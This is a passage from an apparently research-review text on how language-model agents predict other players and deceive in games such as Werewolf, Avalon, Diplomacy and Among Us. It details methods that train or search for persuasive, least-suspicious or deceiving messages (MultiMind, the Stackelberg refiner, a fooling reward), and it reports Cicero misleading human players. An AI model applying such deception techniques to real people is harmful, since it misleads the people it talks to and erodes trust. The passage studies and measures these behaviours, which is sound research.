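The Brier score is a standard measure of the accuracy of predictions given as probabilities. For each suspect, the outcome is 1 if the suspect is guilty and 0 if not. The score is the average squared difference between the agent's probability of guilt and the outcome, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

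Suppose a villager gives the other four players probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first is the werewolf. The score is

(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.22 / 4 = 0.055

A villager who gives everyone 0.25 scores (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875. If the werewolf is instead the second player, the first villager scores 0.255, which is worse than giving everyone 0.25. Some researchers add up the squares without averaging them, which turns a score of 0.055 into 0.22, so it's important to check which version a paper uses.

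The Brier score, where lower is better, has two advantages over counting how often the top suspect is guilty. First, it rewards justified confidence. A villager who gives the werewolf a probability of 0.28 and each of the other three players 0.24 has the right top suspect, but scores 0.173, only slightly better than the 0.188 for giving all four the same probability. Second, exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. If a villager's real beliefs are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, reporting them honestly gives an expected score of 0.145, while claiming to be certain about the first player gives 0.2.

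A Brier score should be compared with a baseline from the same game. The tables in Gao and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.160. In their game, a player who isn't a werewolf faces three werewolves among eight other players, and giving each of the eight a probability of 3/8 would score 0.234 at the start of the game. The average is well below that, but only slightly below 0.1875, the baseline when a quarter of the other players are werewolves. The 0.160 also includes the werewolves' own tables, which probably lower the average because werewolves know who their partners are.

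The same problem affects the share of tables whose top suspect was a werewolf. That share was 69% when everyone had a table and 49% when only the villagers' side did. A random pick from the eight would be a werewolf 38% of the time.

### Roles, moves and beliefs

Eve, the werewolf in the five-player game, knows that everyone else is a villager, so a perfect score for predicting their roles would not measure how well she models them. To find out whether Eve can deceive Ada, experimenters need to ask Eve what Ada will do next or what Ada believes.

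Predictions about moves are easy to check. Eve can give a probability that Ada will vote for Ben, and the experimenter can compare it with Ada's actual vote. When a move is a number, the experimenter can ask the agent to predict that number. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a game in which four players put tokens into a shared pot. One prompt asks an agent to predict the other three players' average contribution in the next round and reply with only that prediction. If the agent answers 8 and the average is 10, the error is 2. Averaging the errors both with and without their signs shows whether the agent consistently predicts too high or too low.

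Predictions about another player's beliefs are harder to score, because the game log doesn't contain those beliefs. If Eve estimates that Ada gives Ben a 40% chance of being the werewolf, the experimenter has to ask Ada for her own estimate, as some experimenters do before and after each meeting. If Ada says 25%, Eve is off by 15 percentage points, assuming that Ada's answer is sincere.

An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. Eve might know exactly how much Ada suspects Ben and still predict her vote wrongly, because Ada decides at the last moment to vote with Dan.

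### Do agents keep track of incentives?

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can reasonably vote for whoever looks most suspicious without thinking about what anyone wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a player called the Jester, who wins only by being voted out and therefore tries to look suspicious. If the group votes the Jester out, both the villagers and the werewolves lose.

Each game had ten players, all running the same model: two werewolves, the Jester, a doctor and six villagers. In 13 of 20 games with GPT-4.1, the werewolves helped to vote out the Jester on the first day and lost immediately, even though the prompt had warned them that a suspicious player might be the Jester. In another test, which shuffled the roles among the players' names, the villagers won 35% of games with the Jester and all 11 games without one. GPT-4.1 played the ordinary game well as a villager, but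 it struggled when a suspicious player could be either a werewolf or the Jester.

It's less clear what went wrong in the werewolves' reasoning. They may not have realised who the Jester was, or they may have suspected it and joined the majority anyway. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts and guess everyone's role. The model identified the Jester correctly 25% of the time, which Mittal treats as chance because there are four roles. But randomly assigning roles in the right proportions would identify the Jester only about one time in nine, so the transcripts may contain some clues. A better test would be to ask each werewolf, just before the vote, how likely its target is to be the Jester. Mittal also suggests asking agents about their beliefs during the game.

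### Do agents learn from a rival's history?

Payne (2026) made forecasting part of the game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, forecast the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

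The actions range from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000), but the models received descriptions without the numbers. The table shows how far their forecasts were from the rival's actual actions. A positive bias means the model underestimated how aggressive its rival would be.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% |
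| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% |

These averages are hard to interpret because the steps on the ladder are uneven. An error of 85 points could be the difference between a diplomatic protest and a full-scale conventional assault, but near the top it is less than one step. It would help to know the average error of a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action.

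The worst errors came when a rival changed its behaviour. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had signalled. On turn 19, Gemini cited this pattern and forecast an all-out conventional attack, which is 100 on the ladder. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign at 725, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to 1,000. Gemini's error was 625 points measured against GPT-5.2's choice, or 900 measured against what happened. The first figure is fairer because nobody could have predicted the accident.

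Gemini had learned from its rival's history, but it hadn't allowed enough for the deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The deadline appears to have changed how it played, though the scenarios also differed in other ways.

Opponents that reason in a consistent way are easier to learn. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against three programs, each of which reasoned about its opponent to a different fixed depth. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose with the program's depth of reasoning, while people's fell slightly.

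An agent can also rely too much on what it learned in past games. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five agents running GPT-5.1 played 50 games of Avalon in a row. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they could read in later games. By game 20, Alice and Diana had been described favourably most often, and Bob and Eve least often. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana took part in 46% more quests than Bob and Eve.

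So the agents' notes seem to have affected whom they trusted, but it's doubtful whether the notes should have. The game assigned new roles at random each time, and all five agents ran the same model, so a player's past loyalty didn't predict which side they would be on next. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap". Agents described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil, so a player may have earned a better reputation just by drawing more good roles. The agents also wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, so the descriptions don't show that anyone could tell how Bob was playing during the game.

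### How asking can change the play

Asking an agent for a prediction can change how it plays. In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points when it only chose whether to work. When it had to predict the employer's move first, it earned 27.8, about as much as people earned.

Better foresight can't fully explain the improvement. DeepSeek's model improved from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions worse than chance. Instead, the models varied their play more. Without the question, GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time, which an adaptive employer can exploit. When asked, it switched between working and shirking in 70% of rounds. The procedure also turned each prediction into the best reply to it, so the gain may not come from the question alone.

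Showing an agent someone else's predictions can also affect who wins. In Gao and colleagues' Werewolf experiment, the villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games without the suspicion tables and 39% of 200 games with them. Each game was paired with a game in the other condition that used the same random seed, which removes some of the luck. In 58 pairs, the villagers' side won only the game with the tables, and in 21 it won only the game without them.

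But accurate suspicions may not be the reason. The villagers' side won 25% of games when only it had the tables and 31% when only the werewolves had them. It is strange that the villagers' side benefited more when its opponents got the information, and Gao and colleagues do not settle on an explanation. They also point out that their comparison group kept a prompt designed around beliefs, with the beliefs removed, so they still need to test a group with an ordinary prompt.

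Payne's models had to make a forecast before every move and explain any mismatch between the forecast and their action. This may have made their play more calculating, but testing that would require a group of games without forecasts.

To check for this effect in the five-player game, an experimenter could run three groups with the same models, roles and speaking order:

- In the first, nobody asks Eve anything.
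- In the second, Eve predicts Ada's vote before speaking.
- In the third, Eve answers a question of similar length that isn't about anyone's beliefs, such as who has spoken so far.

If the second group plays differently from the first but the third doesn't, the prediction is probably responsible. If both differ, stopping to answer any question may have the same effect. The experimenter should compare the messages and votes as well as the wins, because asking could change what Eve says without changing who wins. The groups also need to be large, because with 100 unpaired games in each and win rates near 50%, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

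The experimenter can also ask a copy of Eve for a prediction. They duplicate the conversation just before Eve speaks, question the copy, and let the original continue without seeing the question or the answer, which leaves the game undisturbed. However, this only shows what Eve would have predicted if asked, and the original may have spoken without making any prediction.

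## How predictions are turned into persuasive messages

An agent that can predict how Ada will vote still has to decide what to tell her. In the general method, the agent predicts how the listeners would respond to each message it could send, weighs each response by its value, and sends the message with the highest total.

### The expected value of a message

If *m* is a message and *r* is one possible combination of responses, the expected value of the message is

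*V*(*m*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *m*) × *U*(*r*)

The sum covers every possible combination of responses, *r*. *P*(*r* | *m*) is the probability of *r* after the message *m*, and *U*(*r*) is the value of *r* to the speaker.

Suppose Ben and Cleo have said they will vote for Eve, the werewolf, and Eve will vote for Ben. Ada and Dan are each undecided between Eve and Ben. Eve needs both of them to vote for Ben, because with only one she loses by three votes to two. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the value of a message is the chance that it wins both votes. Eve considers two messages:

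- Pointing out that Ben has accused two people would win over Ada and Dan with probability 0.6 each. If their votes are independent, it succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.
- Repeating an argument that Ada made earlier would win over Ada with probability 0.9 and Dan with probability 0.5. It succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time.

So Eve should repeat Ada's argument. But if the true probability of persuading Dan is 0.35, that message succeeds only 31.5% of the time, and Eve should have talked about Ben's accusations instead. Repeating Ada's argument is the wrong choice if Eve overestimates Dan's probability by more than ten percentage points. Comparing the average number of persuaded voters would hide the mistake, because Ada's argument still has the higher average at 0.35 (1.25, compared with 1.2).

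Independence is also doubtful when players copy each other. With the same individual probabilities, the remark about Ben could win both votes 20% to 60% of the time, depending on how strongly the two votes are correlated, while the range for Ada's argument is 40% to 50%. If Ada and Dan nearly always vote alike, the remark about Ben is the better choice.

The formula doesn't depend on whether a message is true, so an honest villager can use it too. In a longer game, *U* should also include the harm from getting caught, since a lie that wins one vote may cause the agent to lose the next. An agent can also persuade people without making these calculations.

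No agent can compare every possible sentence and every possible reaction to it, so each design simplifies the problem somewhere.

### How Cicero wrote its messages

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, is the best-known early example. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system in which a planner chose the moves and a language model put them into words. On each turn, Cicero worked as follows:

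1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the move that did best against those predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fitted what it had already said.
3. For each player it was talking to, it considered the moves that player might plausibly make and picked the one that was best for Cicero.
4. The language model wrote candidate messages to match these two planned moves. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, it might ask Italy for support there.
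5. Filters removed nonsense and messages that contradicted the plan. Another filter predicted everyone's moves again as if Cicero had sent the message, and removed the message if it made Cicero's planned move less valuable.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message.

The predictions in the first step combined human habit with self-interest. If we hold everyone else's play fixed, the predicted probability of a move *a* is proportional to

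τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Here τ(*a*) is how likely a typical person is to make move *a* after this conversation, *Q*(*a*) is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows τ. Suppose England has promised to retreat, and people who make that promise retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England and λ is 0.1, the weight on attacking rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × e, or 0.54, while the weight on retreating stays at 0.8. The predicted chance of an attack is then 0.54/1.34, or about 40%. Cicero therefore gave promises less weight when breaking them was worth more to the player, without having to determine whether a particular message was a lie.

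The planner needed data on human habits because cooperation depends on what people do, and an agent that learns only by playing against itself learns what perfect copies of itself would do (Meta AI, 2022).

The last filter comes closest to the expected-value formula, but it only rejected bad messages and didn't look for the best one. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it might build or damage trust over the rest of the game.

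Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Its design partly supports this claim, because Cicero based each message on the move it intended to make at that moment. In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its mind after making an agreement but did not lie intentionally.

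In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagree, citing transcripts of Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the plan with Germany first. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

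Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend was plainly false, but probably not calculated. Its planner evaluated moves on the board, and a language model trained on people's chat could easily have produced such an excuse by imitation. The promise to England is harder to explain away, but the planner supplied only the moves for the current turn, while a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. If the promise concerned a later turn, Cicero could have made it without planning to keep or break it, though England would still have been misled.

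Predicted reactions affected Cicero's messages most clearly when it withheld information. Telling a neighbour about a coming attack would let the neighbour defend, so the value filter was designed to remove messages that revealed such plans. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponents. That description is hard to reconcile with Cicero's planner, which predicted every opponent's moves, although Cicero did not model their beliefs.

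### Whether talk or tactics won Cicero's games

Cicero's high scores don't show that its messages persuaded anyone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they did in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew they were facing an AI. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it also filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance.

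Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand. Both Cicero and the human players made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero's suggestions persuaded humans 10.9% of the time, while suggestions from other humans persuaded them 21.1% of the time. Cicero was also hard to persuade, accepting 8.6% of humans' suggestions.

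People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the 7.1% for messages from other people. Yet the researchers' software flagged a broken commitment to a person in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough, but they provide no evidence that Cicero won by breaking its word more often than people did.

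The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but brought only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count towards victory) than random messages, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more supply centres.

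This suggests that tactics mattered much more than messages, at least when Cicero played against copies of itself. But the copies accepted only 7% of each other's suggestions, so messages had little chance to affect these games. A better test would be to switch off Cicero's messages in games against people.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which it did react. When England agreed to end a fight, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and moved its own forces away. When England replied with hostility, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and stayed to defend. Both accounts could be right, since Cicero could react strongly in a few cases but only weakly overall.

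*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth to warn players when a proposal they receive is likely to be deceptive. Cicero is now mainly of historical interest because general-purpose models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner.

### Asking how a draft will sound

A general-purpose model can also describe in words how other players might react. In ReCon, the method from *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023), the model drafts a speech and is then prompted to predict how each of the other roles, good and evil, would perceive it. The model uses its answer to revise the draft.

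Suppose a model playing Merlin, who must hide from the Assassin, drafts "Player 4 is definitely evil". When asked how the Assassin would interpret this, the model might use second-order reasoning to conclude that such certainty suggests secret knowledge, and change the line to "I didn't like how Player 4 voted".

ReCon needs little compute and no training. But it gives no probabilities, and it improves one draft instead of comparing several. If a change would reassure one listener and alarm another, the record doesn't show how the model weighed the two reactions.

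### Searching for the least suspicious speech

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, replace the verbal prediction with numbers and compare hundreds of possible speeches. Their agent plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game with one night, one day of discussion and one vote. Before speaking, it goes through four steps:

1. A language model reduces everything the players have said to simple statements, such as "Ada suspects Ben" or "Cleo accuses Dan of being the werewolf".
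2. A small neural network uses these statements to fill in a table of suspicions. Each entry is the probability that one player thinks another is the werewolf.
3. The agent searches for a speech of up to three simple statements, along with a facial expression and a tone of voice. For each complete candidate, the network predicts the new table, and the agent adds up everyone's suspicion of itself. It keeps the candidate with the lowest total.
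4. A language model turns the chosen statements into natural speech. The expression and tone appear beside it as text labels, such as "sad".

The researchers trained the network on 5,000 games between language models, asking every player after each speech whom they suspected. For games against people, they trained it further on recordings of human games.

The third step has about 2.8 million possible combinations, of which the agent tries 500. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which uses more of its tries on openings that have scored well but keeps sampling others. Against ReAct, a simple agent that reasons in text before it acts, MultiMind won 51% of games with 200 tries, 66% with 500 and 67% with 1,000. When it picked its 500 candidates at random, it won 57%. The same network scored the candidates each time, so the gain over random picking came from finding speeches that the network rated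 more highly, and the network's predictions were therefore accurate enough to be useful.

Minimising total suspicion can still get a player voted out. Suppose one speech would leave each of Eve's four listeners 30% suspicious of her and less suspicious of anyone else. The total is 1.2, and all four vote for Eve. Another speech would leave Ada and Ben 70% suspicious of her and Cleo and Dan only 5% suspicious. The total is 1.5, but Eve gets only two votes, and she survives if she, Cleo and Dan all vote for Ben. MultiMind would choose the first speech because its total is lower, and Eve would be voted out.

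In 400 games with randomly mixed agents, MultiMind won 70.9% of the time as the werewolf. The next best agent won 67.1%, but both agents played that role fewer than 90 times, so chance could easily explain the gap. On the villagers' side, MultiMind won 44.4% of the time, compared with at most 37.2% for the others. This gap is larger and based on more games.

Eight people then played ten games each against mixtures of these agents. They voted for MultiMind 0.19 times per game, slightly less often than the 0.22 for the next-lowest agent. With eight people, this difference is too small to show much.

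### Training a speaker on the next player's reply

MultiMind searches before each speech. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, instead train a model to write persuasively, so that it needs no search during the game. The name comes from a type of game in economics in which one player moves first and takes the other's likely response into account. Each training example is one turn in a recorded game:

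1. A large language model lists three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. It also drafts a message.
2. A smaller model, the refiner, rewrites the draft in eight ways.
3. A third model stands in for the next player. For each version, it calculates how likely the next player would be to give each of the six replies.
4. Training makes the refiner more likely to write the versions that scored above the average of the eight.

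The score for a version is

*R* = Σ ln *P*(desired reply) − Σ ln *P*(undesired reply)

Suppose there is only one desired reply from Ada, "I'm voting for Ben", and one undesired reply, "I still suspect Eve". A version of Eve's message scores ln 2 (about 0.69) if it makes the desired reply twice as likely as the undesired one, and ln 6 (about 1.79) if six times as likely.

During a real game, the refiner writes one version of the message, and no model predicts the replies. The refiner was trained using predictions from a different model, so it is hard to say whether any particular message is deliberate. The large model that writes the draft may take the listener into account, but the refiner may only have learned which phrases tend to work.

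Zhang and colleagues added the refiner to several existing agents and ran 500 games of each type with randomly mixed players. They included ReCon, so the results usefully compare the two approaches. The plain agent is ReAct, and the figures are win rates.

| Role | Plain agent | ReCon | Plain agent with refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, villagers' side | 17.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Werewolf, werewolves' side | 79.0% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
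| Avalon, good side | 70.5% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Avalon, evil side | 16.0% | 19.5% | 30.9% |

ReCon did worse than the plain agent as a werewolf, possibly because imagining every listener's objections makes a liar too cautious, though the experiment doesn't test this. The refiner helped most on the evil side in Avalon. But in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the plain agent won 40.0% of games as the werewolf without the refiner and 39.6% with it.

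The half of the score that rewards good replies was more useful than the half that penalizes bad ones. In a separate test on ordinary Werewolf, the win rate was 49% with no refiner and stayed at 49% with a refiner trained only to discourage bad replies. It rose to 64% with a refiner trained only to encourage good replies, and to 70% with one trained on both halves. A plausible reason is that a message can make a particular bad reply less likely just by changing the subject.

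The refiner's success is limited evidence of persuasion. The score covers only the next speaker, although everyone votes. It measures what that player says rather than how they vote, and Ada could say "I'm voting for Ben" and then vote for Eve. Training also made the messages longer, so some of the gain may come from length. The researchers could check this by comparing the refined messages with equally long ones from an untrained model.

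The refiner also seemed to help against people. Sixteen volunteers played five games each. With the refiner added, the plain agent received 1.08 votes per game from people, down from 1.58, and its win rate rose from 20.7% to 28.8%.

### The double agent

In all these designs, the researchers decided how the agent should use its predictions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Along* whether training an agent to understand a listener would also make it better at fooling the listener, and vice versa.

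In their task, an attacker tries to find out where someone works. Diana, for example, works in the Operations division, the Support department and the Escalation team. Both sides know which divisions, departments and teams exist. The defender knows Diana's position and has to convince the attacker of a false one. The attacker may start out knowing nothing about her position, only her division, or both her division and her department, and the defender isn't told which.

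If the attacker knows that Diana works in Operations, the defender exposes its lie by saying that she works in Research, but it could succeed by saying that she works in the Logistics department of Operations. The defender therefore has to find out what the attacker knows, but asking too many questions looks evasive. The attacker starts with a trust score of 5 and lowers it when it notices contradictions or evasions. If the score reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender loses. A conversation can run to 29 messages.

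Before each reply, the defender privately writes down what it thinks the attacker knows. In one conversation, a wrong estimate ruined the defender's lie. The attacker knew that a woman called Olivia worked in the AppliedSci department. When the defender said she was in CoreAI, the attacker replied that it had been "under a different impression". The defender wrote in its notes that the attacker now knew Olivia was in CoreAI. It then invented a team for her there, and the attacker's trust fell to zero.

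Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, with two rewards, separately and together:

- The fooling reward is 1 if the attacker ends the conversation believing that it has succeeded, but has a false answer and has learned nothing new that is true. Otherwise it is 0.
- The belief reward is 1 if the defender correctly worked out what the attacker knew at the start. Another language model judges this from the defender's notes and the conversation, without considering whether the attacker was fooled.

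The result was tested on 75 new scenarios, with two conversations for each. The attacker starts with some knowledge in the hard scenarios, which make up about two-thirds of the total.

| Defender | Fooled the attacker, hard scenarios | Fooled the attacker, all scenarios | Correct about the attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Trained with the fooling reward | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
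| Trained with the belief reward | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Trained with both | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 26.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% |

Rewarding only accurate beliefs raised the fooling rate in the hard scenarios from 13% to 41%, and rewarding only fooling raised belief accuracy from 36% to 49%. The paper's introduction gives the gain in belief accuracy as 13% to 35%, but those figures appear to be the fooling rates for the hard scenarios. A second small model, Ministral 3 14B, showed the same pattern, and the belief reward raised its fooling rate in the hard scenarios from 11.5% to 62.5%.

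The averages don't show that the model trained with the belief reward did worse than the untrained model when the attacker knew nothing. It fooled such attackers only about half the time, while the untrained model fooled them roughly 80% of the time, as worked out from the rates for hard scenarios and for all scenarios. When the attacker knows nothing, almost any plausible lie works, and asking questions only reduces trust.

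Longer training made this worse. When Xiao and colleagues trained with the belief reward for 50% longer than usual, the defender ended up always asking questions instead of lying. It was right about the attacker's knowledge 50.7% of the time, but fooled the attacker in only 26% of all scenarios, fewer than before any training.

Both the belief reward and the prompt pushed the model towards deception. The prompt instructed every trained defender to use its estimates to mislead the attacker. In a further test, the researchers removed this strategic advice but kept the defender's role. The belief reward then raised fooling across all scenarios from 28.0% to 34.7%, a smaller gain than with the advice.

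### What the correlation of 0.92 means

Xiao and colleagues also compared six defenders against four versions of the attacker. The defenders that judged the attacker's knowledge more accurately fooled the attacker more often. The average correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each correlation is calculated from only six defenders. Five of them are versions of the same model, and training could have improved both skills without one causing the other. Leaving out the untrained version also lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.64 against an attacker that cross-examines the defender. A correlation between averages cannot show that the defender's estimate in a particular conversation led to its next lie.

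A separate experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. The researchers told the untrained Qwen3-14B exactly what the attacker knew and changed nothing else, and its fooling rate in the hard scenarios rose from 16.7% to 59.4%. With the same help, Gemini 3 Pro's rate across all scenarios rose from 58.7% to 99.3%. So knowing what the attacker knows makes these models much better at deceiving it, and Gemini's main difficulty was getting that knowledge. In ordinary conversations, the models may still write down an estimate and then not use it.

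All of these results depend on a simulated attacker, which in the main experiments was Gemini 3 Flash following instructions about when to lose trust and when to stop. Changing those instructions changed the results. The defender trained with both rewards fooled the usual attacker in 42.4% of hard scenarios, but fooled the attacker that cross-examined it in only 31.2%.

Stronger models in the attacker's role were no harder to fool. The untrained Qwen3-14B fooled an attacker running on GPT-5.4 in 50.7% of all scenarios and one running on Gemini 3 Flash in 36.0%. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker's strategy matters more than its model. It also means that a defender may be learning to exploit one set of attacker instructions. The experiments included no human attackers, who could ring the front desk, ask a colleague or come back a week later when looking for Diana.

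## Counting lies, broken promises and misleading statements

The defender in the office task had one secret to protect, so its lies were easy to spot. In most games, an agent says some things that are false, some that are true but misleading, and many, such as questions and proposals, that are neither true nor false. An experimenter has to decide which of these to count before reporting how often an agent lied.

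### From transcript to labels

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the transcript into claims. "I was with Dan, and Ben was alone near the body" contains two claims. "Let's vote for Ben" contains none.
2. Compare each claim with the game's log. The log settles claims about cards, positions, votes and earlier messages. For "I suspect Ben", the experimenter needs a belief that the agent stated privately before speaking.
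3. Establish what the speaker knew, by reconstructing what it had seen and heard up to that moment. If an agent never entered the room with the body, a false statement about that room may be a mistake.
4. Label the claim. A false claim is a lie if the speaker knew it was false and an honest mistake if the speaker believed it. For a true claim, the experimenter writes down what a listener would probably conclude from it. If the speaker knew that conclusion was false and stood to gain from it, the claim is a misleading truth.

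The last step needs the most judgement, so the experimenter should write the rules for it before reading the transcripts.

Suppose Eve, the werewolf, sends 20 messages with at most one claim each. Three are false. She says twice that she is a villager, and she says that Dan has accused nobody, having overlooked an accusation he made earlier. Another five messages are true but misleading, like her remark that Ben has accused two different people. Three different rates follow from this one transcript:

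- The falsehood rate is 3/20, or 15%.
- The lie rate is 2/20, or 10%, because her statement about Dan was an honest mistake.
- The deception rate is (2 + 5)/20, or 35%.

The last figure is a rate of attempted deception, since the messages may have fooled nobody. The rate also depends on which messages are counted. If eight of the 20 messages are questions and proposals, which can't be lies, Eve lied in 2 of the remaining 12, or 17%.

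### Opposite results from the same game

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players. Every player ran Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. Google's Gemini sorted their statements into three types of deception:

- Falsification means saying something false, such as "I was in Medbay the whole time" when the speaker was in Electrical.
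- Concealment means leaving out something relevant, as when an impostor says it finished its tasks quickly and doesn't mention the kill nearby.
- Equivocation means being vague, as in "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened".

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the rest. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents tended to use ambiguity rather than outright lies, perhaps because safety training discourages false statements more than vague ones.

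A simpler explanation is that the agents asserted few facts, so they had few chances to assert false ones. When Gemini sorted the same dialogue by purpose, 98% of statements were attempts to get others to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next". Only 1.7% of impostors' statements mainly asserted a fact.

The analysis also has no label for honest statements, even though it covers crewmates as well as impostors. A crewmate who says "I didn't really see what happened" is probably telling the truth. The 91.2% therefore doesn't measure how much of the impostors' talk was deceptive.

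Equivocation brought no consistent advantage. Its share was 93.4% in games the crew won and 90.5% in games it lost, and the number of deceptive statements of each type did not predict the winner. Impostors equivocated more in games where the group ejected more players, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also tend to have more discussion, so the number of vague statements would probably rise anyway.

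In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, where the models receive images, walk around and talk in meetings. Two of the researchers annotated 48 game logs and derived 23 types of deception, 11 non-verbal and 12 verbal. Impostors also wrote a private line explaining the purpose of each action, which helps to distinguish an impostor pretending to work from one merely standing near a task.

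A language model then applied the scheme to 192 games, each with two impostors and six crewmates. The table shows how many labels the model assigned in each of the six groups of types.

| Group | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Pretending to do a task | 3,159 |
| Pursuit and killing | Killing only when nobody is watching | 3,271 |
| Reports and meetings | Leaving a body unreported | 261 |
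| Falsification | Inventing an alibi | 4,124 |
| Equivocation | Conceding a point as a defence | 62 |
| Concealment | Speaking with deliberate restraint | 306 |

Falsification makes up 92% of the verbal labels and equivocation 1%, almost the reverse of the result from the 1,100 games. Part of the difference may arise because GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B lie more than Llama 3.2. But the labelling schemes also differ. Ahn and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of falsification and only two of equivocation, and they count an impostor's counter-accusations, the most common verbal type, as falsification. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to apply both schemes to the same transcripts.

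### Deceiving by moving

About 60% of the labels in the table are for actions rather than words. Killing when nobody was watching (0.43) and fleeing after a kill (0.41) had the strongest correlations with winning. The highest correlation for a verbal type was 0.21. Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception.

These correlations partly result from the game's rules. Impostors win mainly by killing, and every kill is another chance to receive both labels. An impostor that kills more often will therefore have more of these labels and more wins, even if hiding and fleeing make no difference. The share of kills that impostors hid from witnesses would be a better comparison. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they label as deception may just be good play.

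The evidence on pretending to do tasks is mixed. Across the 192 games, pretending had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07). In a larger comparison of 12 models, the three most successful impostors pretended 12.6 times per game and the three least successful 1.9 times. Pretending may help impostors win, or stronger models may do more of everything that makes an impostor look normal. Models also succeeded in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash relied heavily on camouflage and won 71% of its games as an impostor, while Kimi K2.5 relied more on false statements and won 67%.

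### Tagging persuasion techniques

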